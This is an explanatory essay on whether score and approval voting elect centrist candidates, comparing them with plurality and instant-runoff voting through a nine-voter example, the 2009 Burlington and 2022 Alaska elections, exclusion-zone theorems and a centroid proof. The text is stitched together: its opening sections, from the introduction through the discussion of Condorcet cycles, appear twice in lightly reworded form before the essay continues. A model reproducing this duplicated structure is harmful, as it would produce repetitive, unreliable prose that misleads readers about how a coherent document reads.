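# Score Voting and Approval Voting: Do They Elect Broadly Appealing Centrists?

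## How do these voting methods work, and what counts as a centrist winner?

Score voting and approval voting are methods for filling a single office, such as mayor or president, when more than two candidates run. Under score voting, each voter rates every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Approval voting is score voting with only two possible scores. Voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Reformers offer both methods as replacements for plurality voting, where each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Another proposed replacement is instant-runoff voting (IRV), where voters rank the candidates. Americans mostly know IRV as ranked-choice voting. San Francisco adopted it in 2004, and Alaska and Maine now use it for statewide elections.

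People support score and approval voting largely because they expect these methods to favor candidates with broad appeal, near the center of opinion, whom plurality voting and IRV often reject. Whether supporters are right depends on how voters fill in their ballots, where the candidates stand, and what "center" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

### One electorate, four counts

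Plurality, approval and score voting are closely related, and the Center for Election Science, a US group that promotes approval voting, describes all three in the same terms. In plurality voting, a voter gives one candidate a 1 and everyone else a 0. In approval voting, a voter can give a 1 to any number of candidates. In score voting, a voter can also give scores between 0 and 1. Under each method, the candidate with the highest total wins.

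Under IRV, officials first count only first choices. If nobody has a majority, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and count again. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Voters don't have to rank everyone. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 130 voters ranked the eliminated candidate first. Ten of them ranked nobody else, so their ballots are no longer counted.

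An example with nine voters shows how much the choice of voting method can matter. Suppose political opinion runs along a line from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with candidate A at 1, B at 5 and C at 9. The voters stand at three spots on the line, and each prefers whoever is closer. They approve of any candidate within 4 points of themselves, and give each candidate a score of 10 minus the distance.

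| Voters | Position | Ranking | Approve of | Scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | A, B, C | A, B | 10, 6, 2 |
| 2 | 6 | B, C, A | B, C | 5, 9, 7 |
| 3 | 9 | C, B, A | B, C | 2, 6, 10 |

Under plurality voting, A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B, even though five of the nine voters like A least. Under IRV, B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. B's two ballots pass to C, who beats A 5 to 4. Under approval voting, B wins with nine approvals, ahead of C with five and A with four. Under score voting, B wins with 60 points to A's 56 and C's 52.

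So the same nine people elect A, B or C depending on the voting method. Many other electorates would elect the same candidate under all four methods, but in this one the middle candidate has few first choices, which voting theorists call a center squeeze. According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), when three candidates are placed on a line, the central one often gets the fewest first choices even when nearest the median voter.

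The approval and score columns hold information that the rankings lack. Two people can both rank the candidates A, B, C even if one likes B nearly as much as A and the other can barely stand B. Eric Pacuit's encyclopedia article *Voting Methods* calls the order of preferences ordinal information and their strength cardinal information. IRV uses only ordinal information. Approval and score voting collect some cardinal information, so their results depend on how voters turn feelings into marks.

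### Where the proposals came from

Several analysts came up with approval voting independently in the 1970s, according to *Approval Voting and the Good Society* (Brams, 1993). One of them was Robert Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell. Weber's essay *Approval Voting* traces the idea to his annoyance at two elections in which he had backed losing candidates. In 1970, two liberal candidates for a New York seat in the US Senate split their side's vote, and the Conservative, James Buckley, won with 39 percent. The next year, a Democrat became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1 percent, 0.2 points ahead of the Republican, while three independents shared the rest.

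The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn did the most to develop the theory of approval voting and promote its use. In *Approval Voting* (1978), they defined the method, proved theorems about it, and predicted that it would help centrist candidates. They also used the 1970 Senate race, in which Charles Goodell, one of the two liberals, came last with 24 percent. They cite an estimate that under approval voting Goodell would have come first, with about 59 percent to about 55 for each rival, because supporters of both rivals would also have voted for him. That estimate is a reconstruction and can't be checked.

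Score voting in its modern form came from the mathematician Warren Smith, who called it range voting. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, used a scale from −1 to 1 and based his argument on utility, a number for how good a candidate's election would be for a given voter. Smith defined the best candidate for society as the one with the highest total utility across all voters. If voters honestly wrote their utilities on the ballot, in common units, adding up the ballots would identify that candidate. Smith called the assumption of such honesty "ridiculous", but he argued from simulations that range voting still came closer to the ideal than its rivals did. Jameson Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* describes both methods as "reinvented", approval voting around 1980 and score voting around 2000, and notes that Greece had used approval voting in elections from about 1860 to 1920.

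Smith's definition doesn't mention the center, so the candidate with the highest total utility could hold any position. Concluding that this candidate is near the middle requires an assumption about how voters' utilities relate to their positions. Theorists use a map of political positions to make that assumption.

### The median voter and the centroid

The map is the spatial model, which places voters and candidates at points in a space of opinions. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) uses the term "ideal point" for the position a voter likes best. On a single left-right line, a voter has single-peaked preferences if they always prefer the nearer of two positions on the same side of their ideal point. Under the stronger assumption of Euclidean preferences, the voter prefers the nearer of any two positions, even when they are on opposite sides of the ideal point.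 The nine voters above have Euclidean preferences.

Simulations use the same approach as the table. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) places voters and candidates in a square, with economic opinion on one axis and social opinion on the other, and measures the distance from each voter to each candidate. Those distances determine every ballot. Voters name the nearest candidate, rank the others in order of distance, give scores that fall linearly with distance, and approve of the nearest candidate plus any others who are not too much farther away. The comparison is clean because the voters are identical under every method, but it assumes that they all vote sincerely and know exactly where every candidate stands.

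When voters are arranged on a line from left to right, the median voter has as many voters on the left as on the right. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal point beats every other position in a two-way majority vote. An alternative that beats each of the others this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist.

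The median position beats any rival to its left. The median voter prefers it, and so does everyone further right, because it is closer to them than the rival is. Together, these voters form a majority, such as five out of nine. The same argument in reverse applies to any rival on the right. With an even number of voters, the two middle positions may tie, and Vlek (2009) explains in *Duncan Black* that the chair of Black's committee would have to settle it.

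Real candidates rarely stand exactly at the median, but the result extends to them if voters have Euclidean preferences. Miller shows that one position then beats another exactly when it is closer to the median voter, so the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the median. Among the nine voters, the median voter is the fifth, at 6. B is 1 point away, C is 3 and A is 5, so B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) gives the example of voters evenly spread from 0 to 1, where the position ½ is a Condorcet winner.

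All of this assumes that voters and candidates can be placed on a line. Without that assumption, there may be no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Black was also thinking mainly of motions before a committee. Vlek gives the school-leaving age as an example of a question where single-peaked preferences are likely, and leaves open how well the theorem fits candidates. This seems to me a fair worry about the whole literature, or at least a reason to treat any line as only an approximation.

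## How do these voting methods work, and what counts as a centrist winner?

Score voting and approval voting are methods for filling a single office, such as mayor or president, when more than two candidates run. Under score voting, each voter rates every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Approval voting allows only two scores, approve or not. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Reformers propose both methods as replacements for plurality voting, where each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A rival reform is instant-runoff voting (IRV), where voters rank the candidates. Americans mostly know it as ranked-choice voting. San Francisco adopted IRV in 2004, and Alaska and Maine now use it for statewide elections.

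People who support score and approval voting do so largely because they expect these methods to favor candidates with broad appeal, near the center of opinion, who often lose under plurality voting and IRV. Whether they are right depends on how voters fill in their ballots, where the candidates stand, and what "center" means. People use the word for at least three different things.

### One electorate, four counts

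The Center for Election Science, a US group that promotes approval voting, describes plurality, approval and score voting as similar methods in which voters give each candidate a number and the candidate with the highest total wins. In plurality voting, a voter gives a 1 to one candidate and a 0 to everyone else. In approval voting, a voter can give a 1 to any number of candidates. Score voting also allows other numbers on a scale.

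In IRV, officials first count only first choices. If nobody has a majority, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice, and count again. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still being counted. Voters don't have to rank every candidate. In an example from *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026), 130 voters put the eliminated candidate first, and 10 of their ballots drop out of the count because they rank nobody else.

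An example with a small electorate shows how much the choice of method can matter. In this example, political opinion runs along a line from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with candidate A at 1, B at 5 and C at 9. Nine voters are at three points on the line, and each prefers closer candidates. They approve of any candidate within 4 points and give each candidate a score of 10 minus the distance.

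| Voters | Position | Ranking | Approve of | Scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | A, B, C | A, B | 10, 6, 2 |
| 2 | 6 | B, C, A | B, C | 5, 9, 7 |
| 3 | 9 | C, B, A | B, C | 2, 6, 10 |

Under plurality voting, A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B, even though five of the nine voters like A least. Under IRV, B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. B's two ballots go to C, who beats A 5 to 4. Under approval voting, B wins with nine approvals, ahead of C with five and A with four. Under score voting, B wins again, with 60 points to A's 56 and C's 52.

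The same nine people therefore elect A, B or C depending on the voting method. Many other electorates would elect the same candidate under all four methods. In this one, the middle candidate has few first choices, and voting theorists call such a candidate's defeat a center squeeze. According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), when three candidates are placed along a line, the central one often gets the fewest first choices, even when closest to the median voter.

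The approval and score columns contain information that the rankings lack. Two people can both rank the candidates A, B, C, while one finds B nearly as good as A and the other can barely stand B. In the encyclopedia article *Voting Methods*, Eric Pacuit calls the order of preferences ordinal information and their strength cardinal information. IRV uses only ordinal information, while approval and score voting collect some cardinal information, so their results depend on how voters turn their feelings into approvals or scores.

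### Where the proposals came from

Brams (1993) recounts in *Approval Voting and the Good Society* that several analysts came up with approval voting independently in the 1970s. One of them was Robert Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell. In his essay *Approval Voting*, Weber traces the idea to two elections in which he had backed losing candidates. In 1970, two liberal candidates for a New York seat in the US Senate split their side's vote, and the Conservative, James Buckley, won with 39 percent. The next year, a Democrat became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1 percent, 0.2 points ahead of the Republican, while three independents shared the rest.

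The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn did much to develop the theory of approval voting and promote its use. Their paper *Approval Voting* (1978) compared the method with other simple ballots and predicted that it would help centrist candidates. It also used the 1970 Senate race, in which Charles Goodell, one of the two liberals, came last with 24 percent. The paper cites an estimate, a reconstruction that can't be tested, that Goodell would have come first under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each rival, because supporters of each rival would also have marked him.

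Score voting in its modern form owes most to the mathematician Warren Smith. His paper *Range voting* (2000) used a scale from −1 to 1 and based its argument on utility, a number for how good a candidate's election would be for a given voter. Smith defined the best candidate for society as the one with the highest total utility across all voters. If voters honestly wrote their utilities on the ballot, adding up the ballots would find that candidate. Smith called the assumption of such honesty "ridiculous", but he argued from simulations that score voting still came closer to the ideal than its rivals did. Jameson Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* says that approval voting was reinvented around 1980 and score voting around 2000, and notes that Greece held approval elections from about 1860 to 1920.

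Under Smith's definition, the candidate with the highest total utility could hold any political position, not necessarily a centrist one. Concluding that this candidate is near the middle requires an assumption about how voters' utilities relate to their positions. Theorists use a map of political positions to make that assumption.

### The median voter and the centroid

The spatial model places voters and candidates at points on a map of opinions. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) calls the position a voter likes best the voter's ideal point. On a single left-right line, a voter has single-peaked preferences if the voter always prefers the nearer of two positions on the same side of the ideal point. Euclidean preferences are a stronger assumption, under which the voter prefers the nearer of any two positions, even if they are on opposite sides. The nine voters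 above have Euclidean preferences.

Simulations build ballots much as the table does. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) places voters and candidates in a square, with economic opinion on one axis and social opinion on the other, and derives every ballot from the distance between each voter and each candidate. The voter names the nearest candidate, ranks the others in order of distance, gives scores that fall linearly with distance, and approves of the nearest candidate and any others not much farther away. The comparison is clean because the voters are identical under every method. The simulation also assumes that all voters vote sincerely and know exactly where every candidate stands.

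When voters are arranged on a line from left to right, the median voter has as many voters on the left as on the right. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal point beats every other position in a two-way majority vote. An alternative that beats each of the others this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist.

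The proof starts with any rival position to the left of the median. The median voter prefers the median position to this rival. So does everyone further right, because both positions lie to their left and the median is closer. Together these voters form a majority, which with nine voters means the median voter plus the four to the right. The same argument, reversed, applies to any rival on the right. With an even number of voters, the two middle positions may tie, and in Black's committee the chair would then have to decide (Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*).

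Real candidates rarely stand exactly at the median, but the result extends to them if voters have Euclidean preferences. Miller shows that one position then beats another exactly when it is closer to the median voter, so the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the median. Among the nine voters, the median voter is the fifth from either end, at 6. B is 1 point away, C is 3 and A is 5, and B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) gives a simpler example in which voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the position ½ is a Condorcet winner.

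All of this depends on candidates and voters lying along a single line. Otherwise, there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Black's examples were also mostly motions before a committee. Single-peaked preferences seem likely on a question such as the legal school-leaving age, and Vlek asks how well the theorem applies to candidates. This doubt is fair, because people also vote on competence and character.

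The center can mean the median voter's position or the centroid, which is the average position of all voters. If five voters are at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the median is 3 and the centroid is 5. In a two-way vote, a candidate at 3 beats a candidate at 5 by three votes to two. If the last voter moves from 10 to 15, the centroid rises to 6 but the median stays at 3, because the median depends only on how many voters are on each side. Score totals depend on distance, as the centroid does, which is why the centroid often comes up in arguments about score voting. The centroid can also be a position that few or no voters hold. In the first example it is 5, and the nearest voter is at 3.

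With two or more dimensions, theorists have to choose a replacement for the median. Mukherjee uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters, because a few extreme voters shift it less than they shift the average. Caplin and Nalebuff's *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) defends the average instead. It proves that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win a 64 percent majority against the mean voter's favorite position. This guarantee is weaker than Black's, since a rival could still win with 55 percent.

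### Three things people mean by "centrist"

In the spatial model, a centrist is a candidate in the middle of the voters in that election, measured by either the median or the centroid. Journalists usually mean a candidate in the middle of the country's political spectrum, and reformers often mean one whom many people find acceptable. A candidate who fits one of these descriptions may or may not fit the others.

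A centrist in one district may not be a centrist in the country as a whole. Suppose a country has nine voters at positions 1 to 9 on a left-right scale, divided into districts of voters 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. The national median is 5, but in the leftmost district a candidate at 5 is to the right of every voter and loses 3 to 0 to a candidate at 2. A method that reliably finds the middle of each electorate would elect representatives at 2, 5 and 8, and only the one at 5 would look moderate nationally.

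American states differ in this way. McCune and colleagues build on a model by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who used a survey of over 50,000 Americans to place each state's voters on a line. In most states the voters form two camps. The exceptions tend to be firmly Democratic or firmly Republican states, such as Massachusetts and North Dakota. Both teams judge a winner by the distance to that state's own median voter, so a winner whom the national press calls a staunch liberal could count as a centrist in Massachusetts. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist third-party candidate George Wallace won five states with 13.5 percent of the national vote. Winning a state doesn't prove that he stood at its median, but those five electorates clearly differed sharply from the country as a whole.

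Researchers disagree about how to place voters on a left-right line. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz put strong Democrats and strong Republicans at the two ends and people who lean to neither party in the middle. McCune and colleagues object that a voter with no party might be a right-wing libertarian, and that someone on the far left might find the Democrats too moderate to identify with strongly. They instead use voters' descriptions of themselves, from "very liberal" to "very conservative", and get three clusters of voters, whereas the earlier model usually had two.

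Acceptability depends on how tolerant voters are as well as on where they stand. If the nine voters approve only of candidates within 3 points, instead of 4 as before, C wins with five approvals, A gets four, and B gets only two, even though B is still the Condorcet winner and the candidate nearest the median. Conversely, a popular governor from one end of the spectrum may be acceptable to voters who disagree with most of the governor's platform.

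Brams and Fishburn had acceptability in mind at least as much as position, and they argue that being acceptable to the most voters is the proper test for a president. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, says approval voting should stop a candidate who is the favorite of a plurality but "anathema to the majority". For the 1968 election, Brams and Fishburn report Kiewiet's estimates, which are based on a survey of how warmly people felt toward each candidate. If voters had approved everyone they found acceptable, Richard Nixon would have had about 69.8 percent approval, Hubert Humphrey 60.8 and George Wallace 21.3. Kiewiet's second estimate kept voters' feelings the same but assumed they used their approvals to separate the two front-runners, which lowered Nixon to 53.4 percent and Humphrey to 46.6.

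## Why can plurality and instant-runoff voting reject the candidate in the middle?

A candidate whom most voters find acceptable may be the first choice of very few. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so wide support doesn't help such a candidate. Instant-runoff voting can eliminate the candidate before the second-place rankings that would have helped are counted.

### A hundred voters

*IRV "center squeeze" pathology*, a page on a website that promotes score voting, gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates.

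| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Right | Center | Left |
| 33 | Left | Center | Right |
| 22 | Center | Left | Right |
| 10 | Center | Right | Left |

Right wins under plurality voting with 35 votes, ahead of Left with 33 and Center with 32. Under IRV, Center is eliminated first. Of Center's 32 voters, 22 prefer Left and 10 prefer Right, so Left wins the final round 55 to 45. Yet Center would beat either of them one on one. Left's supporters all prefer Center to Right, so Center would beat Right 65 to 35, and Right's supporters all prefer Center to Left, so Center would beat Left 67 to 33.

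All 68 voters on the two wings ranked Center second, but IRV never counts those second choices because Left and Right both stay in the race to the end. If two of Left's supporters had put Center first, Left would have been eliminated instead, and Center would have won 65 to 35.

Suppose the same voters use score voting, and all give 10 points to their first choice, 5 to their second and 0 to their third. Center wins with 660 points, 320 from its own supporters and 340 from the wings, while Left gets 440 and Right gets 400. The 5s are an assumption, but Center would still beat Left by 456 to 440 if wing voters gave it only 2 points each. If they gave it 1 point each, Left would win.

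Under approval voting, the result depends on how many wing voters approve Center along with their favorite, and on whether Center's supporters approve a second choice. If all 32 of those supporters do, Left has 55 approvals and Right has 45. Center starts with 32 and needs approval from more than 23 of the 68 wing voters, or about 34 percent. If Center's supporters approve only Center, the strongest rival is Right with 35, and approval from about 4.5 percent of wing voters is enough for Center to win in a large electorate with these proportions. Center's supporters can therefore hurt their own candidate by approving a second choice. If every voter approves just one candidate, Right wins, as under plurality voting.

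In the spatial model, a middle candidate may get few first choices because there are rivals on both sides. When three candidates stand on a line, the middle one is nearest only to voters between two midpoints, one halfway to each rival. The stretch between those midpoints is always half as long as the distance between the rivals. If the rivals stand at 2 and 8 on a line from 0 to 10, that stretch is 3 points long wherever the middle candidate stands between them. The outer candidates are also nearest to everyone beyond them, out to the ends of the line. If voters are spread evenly and the middle candidate stands at 5, the three get 35, 30 and 35 percent of first choices.

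A divided electorate makes it harder for a center candidate to win, because fewer voters are in the middle. In *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell*, Haensch fits a curve to a 2025 Pew survey that places Americans on a scale from Democrat at −2 to Republican at 2, then puts candidates at −1.8, 0.4 and 1.6. The center candidate is the nearest one for voters between −0.7 and 1, where the curve dips. The left candidate wins under plurality voting. Under IRV, the center candidate is eliminated and the win goes to the right candidate, who is slightly closer to the middle than the left candidate. The survey scale measures party loyalty, which is only a rough guide to opinion, so the example illustrates the squeeze but can't show how common it is.

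### Burlington and Alaska

Some election offices release every ranked ballot, so researchers can check how each pair of candidates would have fared one on one. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, did this for 182 American IRV elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. All but one had a Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner lost two of these elections, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022.

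| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Wright 2,951; Kiss 2,585; Montroll 2,063; Smith 1,306 | Peltola 75,799; Palin 58,973; Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,314; Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266; Palin 86,026 |
| One on one with the IRV winner | Montroll 4,067; Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859; Peltola 79,451 |
| One on one with the runner-up | Montroll 4,597; Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217; Palin 63,618 |

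In Burlington, Bob Kiss of the left-wing Progressive Party ran for reelection against the Democrat Andy Montroll, the Republican Kurt Wright, the independent Dan Smith and a Green. The first-round figures come from RCVis' *2009 Burlington mayoral election*. After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554, so Montroll was eliminated next. According to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021), 1,332 of Montroll's ballots then went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, while 455 ranked neither, so Kiss won. Wright would have won under plurality voting, as *BallotRank* (2026) points out. The election closely matches the 100-voter example, since plurality voting and IRV pick candidates from opposite sides and both reject the one who would beat every other candidate head-to-head.

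Gierzynski (2024), in *Instant Runoff Voting*, puts Montroll ahead of Kiss by 54 to 46 percent and ahead of Wright by 56 to 44 in head-to-head comparisons, though published counts of these ballots differ by a few votes. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The Performance of Instant Runoff Voting in Burlington Vermont*, calls Wright the spoiler, because without him Montroll would have met Kiss in the final round and won by 588 votes. About 1,500 of Wright's voters ranked Montroll ahead of Kiss. By putting Wright first, they helped elect the candidate they liked least of the three. If 372 of them had put Montroll first, Montroll would have won.

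In Alaska's election to replace the late Representative Don Young, Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and former vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, reconstructs the count from the ballots. Begich came last with 28.5 percent and was eliminated. Of his voters, 27,053 preferred Palin, 15,467 preferred Peltola and 11,290 ranked nobody else. Peltola beat Palin in the final round with 51.5 percent, but Begich would have won head-to-head against either of them, with 52.5 percent against Peltola and 61.4 percent against Palin. Unlike in Burlington, the IRV winner also had the most first choices.

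Because the result depends so much on who drops out first, a candidate can lose by gaining supporters. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) imagine that 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have dropped out before Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. They still don't think the election discredits IRV. The race was close and had unusual politics, and if Begich had won, Peltola's supporters could have complained that she had the most first choices.

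The ballots support calling Montroll and Begich the candidates in the middle. If three candidates hold different positions on a single political spectrum and voters prefer those closer to their own views, nobody should rank the middle candidate last. Among Alaskans who ranked at least two candidates, only 6 percent put Begich last, compared with 48 percent for Palin and 46 percent for Peltola. The corresponding figure for Montroll among Burlington's final three candidates was 13 percent. Both were in the middle only relative to their rivals and the voters in those elections.

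A candidate who comes last in first choices hasn't necessarily been squeezed out. Peltola, Palin and Begich ran again in November 2022, along with a Libertarian, and Begich again dropped out before Palin. But Clelland finds that Peltola would have beaten each of them one-on-one with about 55 percent, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner. Other elections come close to a squeeze unnoticed. In a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate, the three candidates had 5,653, 5,535 and 5,521 first choices, according to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*. The leader, Cathy Giessel, won and was also the Condorcet winner. With 133 fewer first choices, she would have been eliminated first.

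Two failures in 181 elections is a rate of about 1 percent, and Graham-Squire and McCune note that it would be lower if they added elections with a first-round majority. This is good evidence that IRV usually elects the Condorcet winner in American elections. It is weaker evidence of how IRV treats a strong centrist between two strong rivals, because many of these elections may not have had such a candidate, and the count leaves out centrists who decided not to run. In simulations, the failure rate depends heavily on how voters and candidates are distributed.

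Burlington's voters repealed IRV after the 2009 election, but Alaskans have kept it. They narrowly rejected repeal in 2024 and rejected it again in November 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). Unofficial results in Percival (2026), *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, put the second vote at 53.5 to 46.5 percent against repeal. The measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules meant to identify the sources of political donations, so the vote wasn't only about IRV.

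### What ranked ballots can't reveal

The ballots don't show whether Montroll and Begich would have won under approval or score voting, because rankings don't measure how strongly people felt. The 34,049 Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third may have liked Begich or only wanted to keep Peltola out. Another 56,309 voters ranked just one candidate. They may have disliked the other two equally or not bothered to rank them.

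Clelland calculates the range of possible approval totals, assuming that voters approve their first choice and not their last, and that those who ranked only one candidate approve only that one. Begich could have anywhere from 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, Peltola from 75,799 to 94,918, and Palin from 58,973 to 90,671. Begich has the widest range because so many people ranked him second. In principle any of the three could win, even Palin, whom both rivals would beat one on one. For Palin to win, voters would have to refuse to approve anyone from the other party, and Begich's supporters would have to approve Palin much more often than Palin's supporters approve Begich.

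A simpler assumption is that the same share of each group approves its second choice. Clelland finds that Begich would overtake Peltola if that share reached about 36 percent. She thinks it would probably have been lower, since voters in local approval elections in Fargo and St. Louis usually approved few candidates, and so Peltola would probably have won. The race looks closer than that, because Clelland expresses the threshold as 1.36 approvals per ballot, but the 36 percent applies only to people who ranked more than one candidate. Averaged over all ballots, the threshold is about 1.25. Voters in three-candidate St. Louis races averaged 1.1 or 1.2 approvals, slightly too few for Begich to win.

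The same calculation works for score voting. If voters gave 10 points to their first choice and 0 to their last, Begich would win if second choices averaged a little more than 3.5 points in every group. If we count only Burlington's final three candidates, Montroll would need about 31 percent of second choices to become approvals, or an average score of about 3.1 for second choices. These thresholds are modest, but no one knows whether voters would have met them. Candidates and voters also make different strategic decisions under different methods, as Gierzynski says of IRV and plurality voting, so we couldn't be sure who would have won even if we knew exactly how voters felt about the candidates in 2009 or 2022.

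### The theorem in IRV's favor

IRV may squeeze out centrists, but it can still be better for them than plurality voting is. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) spread voters evenly along a line from 0 to 1, let three or more candidates stand anywhere on it, and have each voter rank the candidates by distance. They prove that if at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, an interval they call an exclusion zone, the IRV winner also stands there. If nobody stands in the zone, the candidate closest to 1/2 wins.

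The proof starts at the point in the count when only one candidate remains in the zone, with rivals on both sides. Those rivals are below 1/6 and above 5/6, so the gap between them is more than 2/3. The candidate in the zone is the nearest one for voters in half of that gap, and so gets more than a third of the vote. With at least three candidates left, whoever comes last has at most a third, so one of the rivals is eliminated. This continues until rivals remain on only one side. The candidate in the zone is then nearest for more than half of the voters and wins.

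Plurality voting offers no such protection, because several moderates can split the centrist vote and let an extreme candidate win with a small share. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a candidate at any position except the exact ends of the line can win under plurality voting if enough others run in the right places. They also calculate that, with three candidates at random positions, IRV elects someone outside the zone only when all three stand outside it, which has a probability of 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. Their formula for plurality voting gives about 11 percent. As the number of candidates grows, the probability falls to zero under IRV and approaches a third under plurality voting.

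But the zone is wide, and a center squeeze can happen inside it. The candidates at 2, 5 and 8 in the earlier example correspond to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on this line. All three are in the zone, and the one at the median still drops out first. A method that always elects the Condorcet winner would elect that candidate. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* shows that the smallest exclusion zone for such methods is the median itself. The theorem rules out extreme winners under IRV but doesn't guarantee a central one, and it doesn't compare IRV with approval or score voting.

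With enough candidates, IRV can even elect someone more extreme than plurality voting would. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, ties aside, this can't happen with up to four candidates if voters are symmetrically spread. Their five-candidate example has candidates at about 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Under plurality voting, the candidate at 0.5 wins with 30 percent. Under IRV, the two at the ends drop out first, and their votes raise the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 to about 35 percent each, so the candidate at 0.5 has the fewest votes and is eliminated next.

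The result also depends on how polarized voters are. When they cluster symmetrically around the middle, the zone runs from the point with a sixth of voters to its left to the point with a sixth to its right. When they lean toward the ends, the guaranteed zone widens and so excludes fewer candidates. If voters are spread symmetrically and more than a third are in each outer quarter of the line, the effect reverses, and candidates in the middle can be shut out. Suppose a third of voters are below 0.2 and a third are above 0.8. If one candidate stands at 0.4 or lower and another at 0.6 or higher, nobody between 0.4 and 0.6 can win. The last remaining candidate on each wing always has more than a third of the vote, so everyone in the middle is eliminated first. It is hard to tell how polarized real electorates are, because researchers disagree about whether American states have two camps of voters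 or three.

All of this assumes that voters rank every candidate honestly, though many ballots in Alaska named only one, and that positions lie on a single line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, by the same three researchers, proves that when voters are spread evenly over a square, or a box with more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. The proof builds a chain of elections. A candidate at the exact center loses the first, and each winner loses the next election against different rivals, until a candidate in a corner wins. Any exclusion zone would have to contain the center, every winner along the chain and the corner. But a corner candidate can lose one on one to a candidate anywhere else, so the zone would have to contain every other position too. So with two or more issues, a more extreme candidate can still win under IRV, however moderate a rival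 is, although the proof doesn't show how often that would happen.

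## How do voters' scores pull the result toward the centroid?

Score voting can give centrists a much stronger guarantee than IRV does, but only if voters score candidates in a particular way. If all voters use the same formula, in which scores fall with the square of the distance to each candidate, the candidate nearest the centroid wins regardless of the number of voters, candidates or issues.

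Because the distance is squared, a candidate 2 units away from a voter loses four times as many points as a candidate 1 unit away, and a candidate 3 units away loses nine times as many. Theorists who use the spatial model often assume that utility falls this way. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) calls the assumption standard and mathematically convenient, but neither quality is evidence about how voters feel. Under other assumptions, a different candidate may win.

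### A proof and an example

Suppose n voters stand along a line, and m is their average position, the centroid. A voter at v gives a candidate at x a score of K − c(x − v)². The numbers K and c are the same for every voter, and c is positive. The candidate with the highest total is then the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the voters. That sum has a useful property:

Sum of (x − v)² over all voters = n(x − m)² + S

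S is the sum of the squared distances from the voters to the centroid. It doesn't depend on x, so it is the same for every candidate. Candidates differ only in n(x − m)², which is smallest for the candidate closest to m.

We can prove the formula by splitting the gap between the candidate and a voter into two parts, x − v = (x − m) + (m − v). Squaring gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − v) + (m − v)². When we add this up over all n voters, the (x − m)² terms come to n(x − m)² and the (m − v)² terms come to S. The middle terms come to 2(x − m) times the sum of the gaps m − v, which is zero because gaps above and below an average cancel out.

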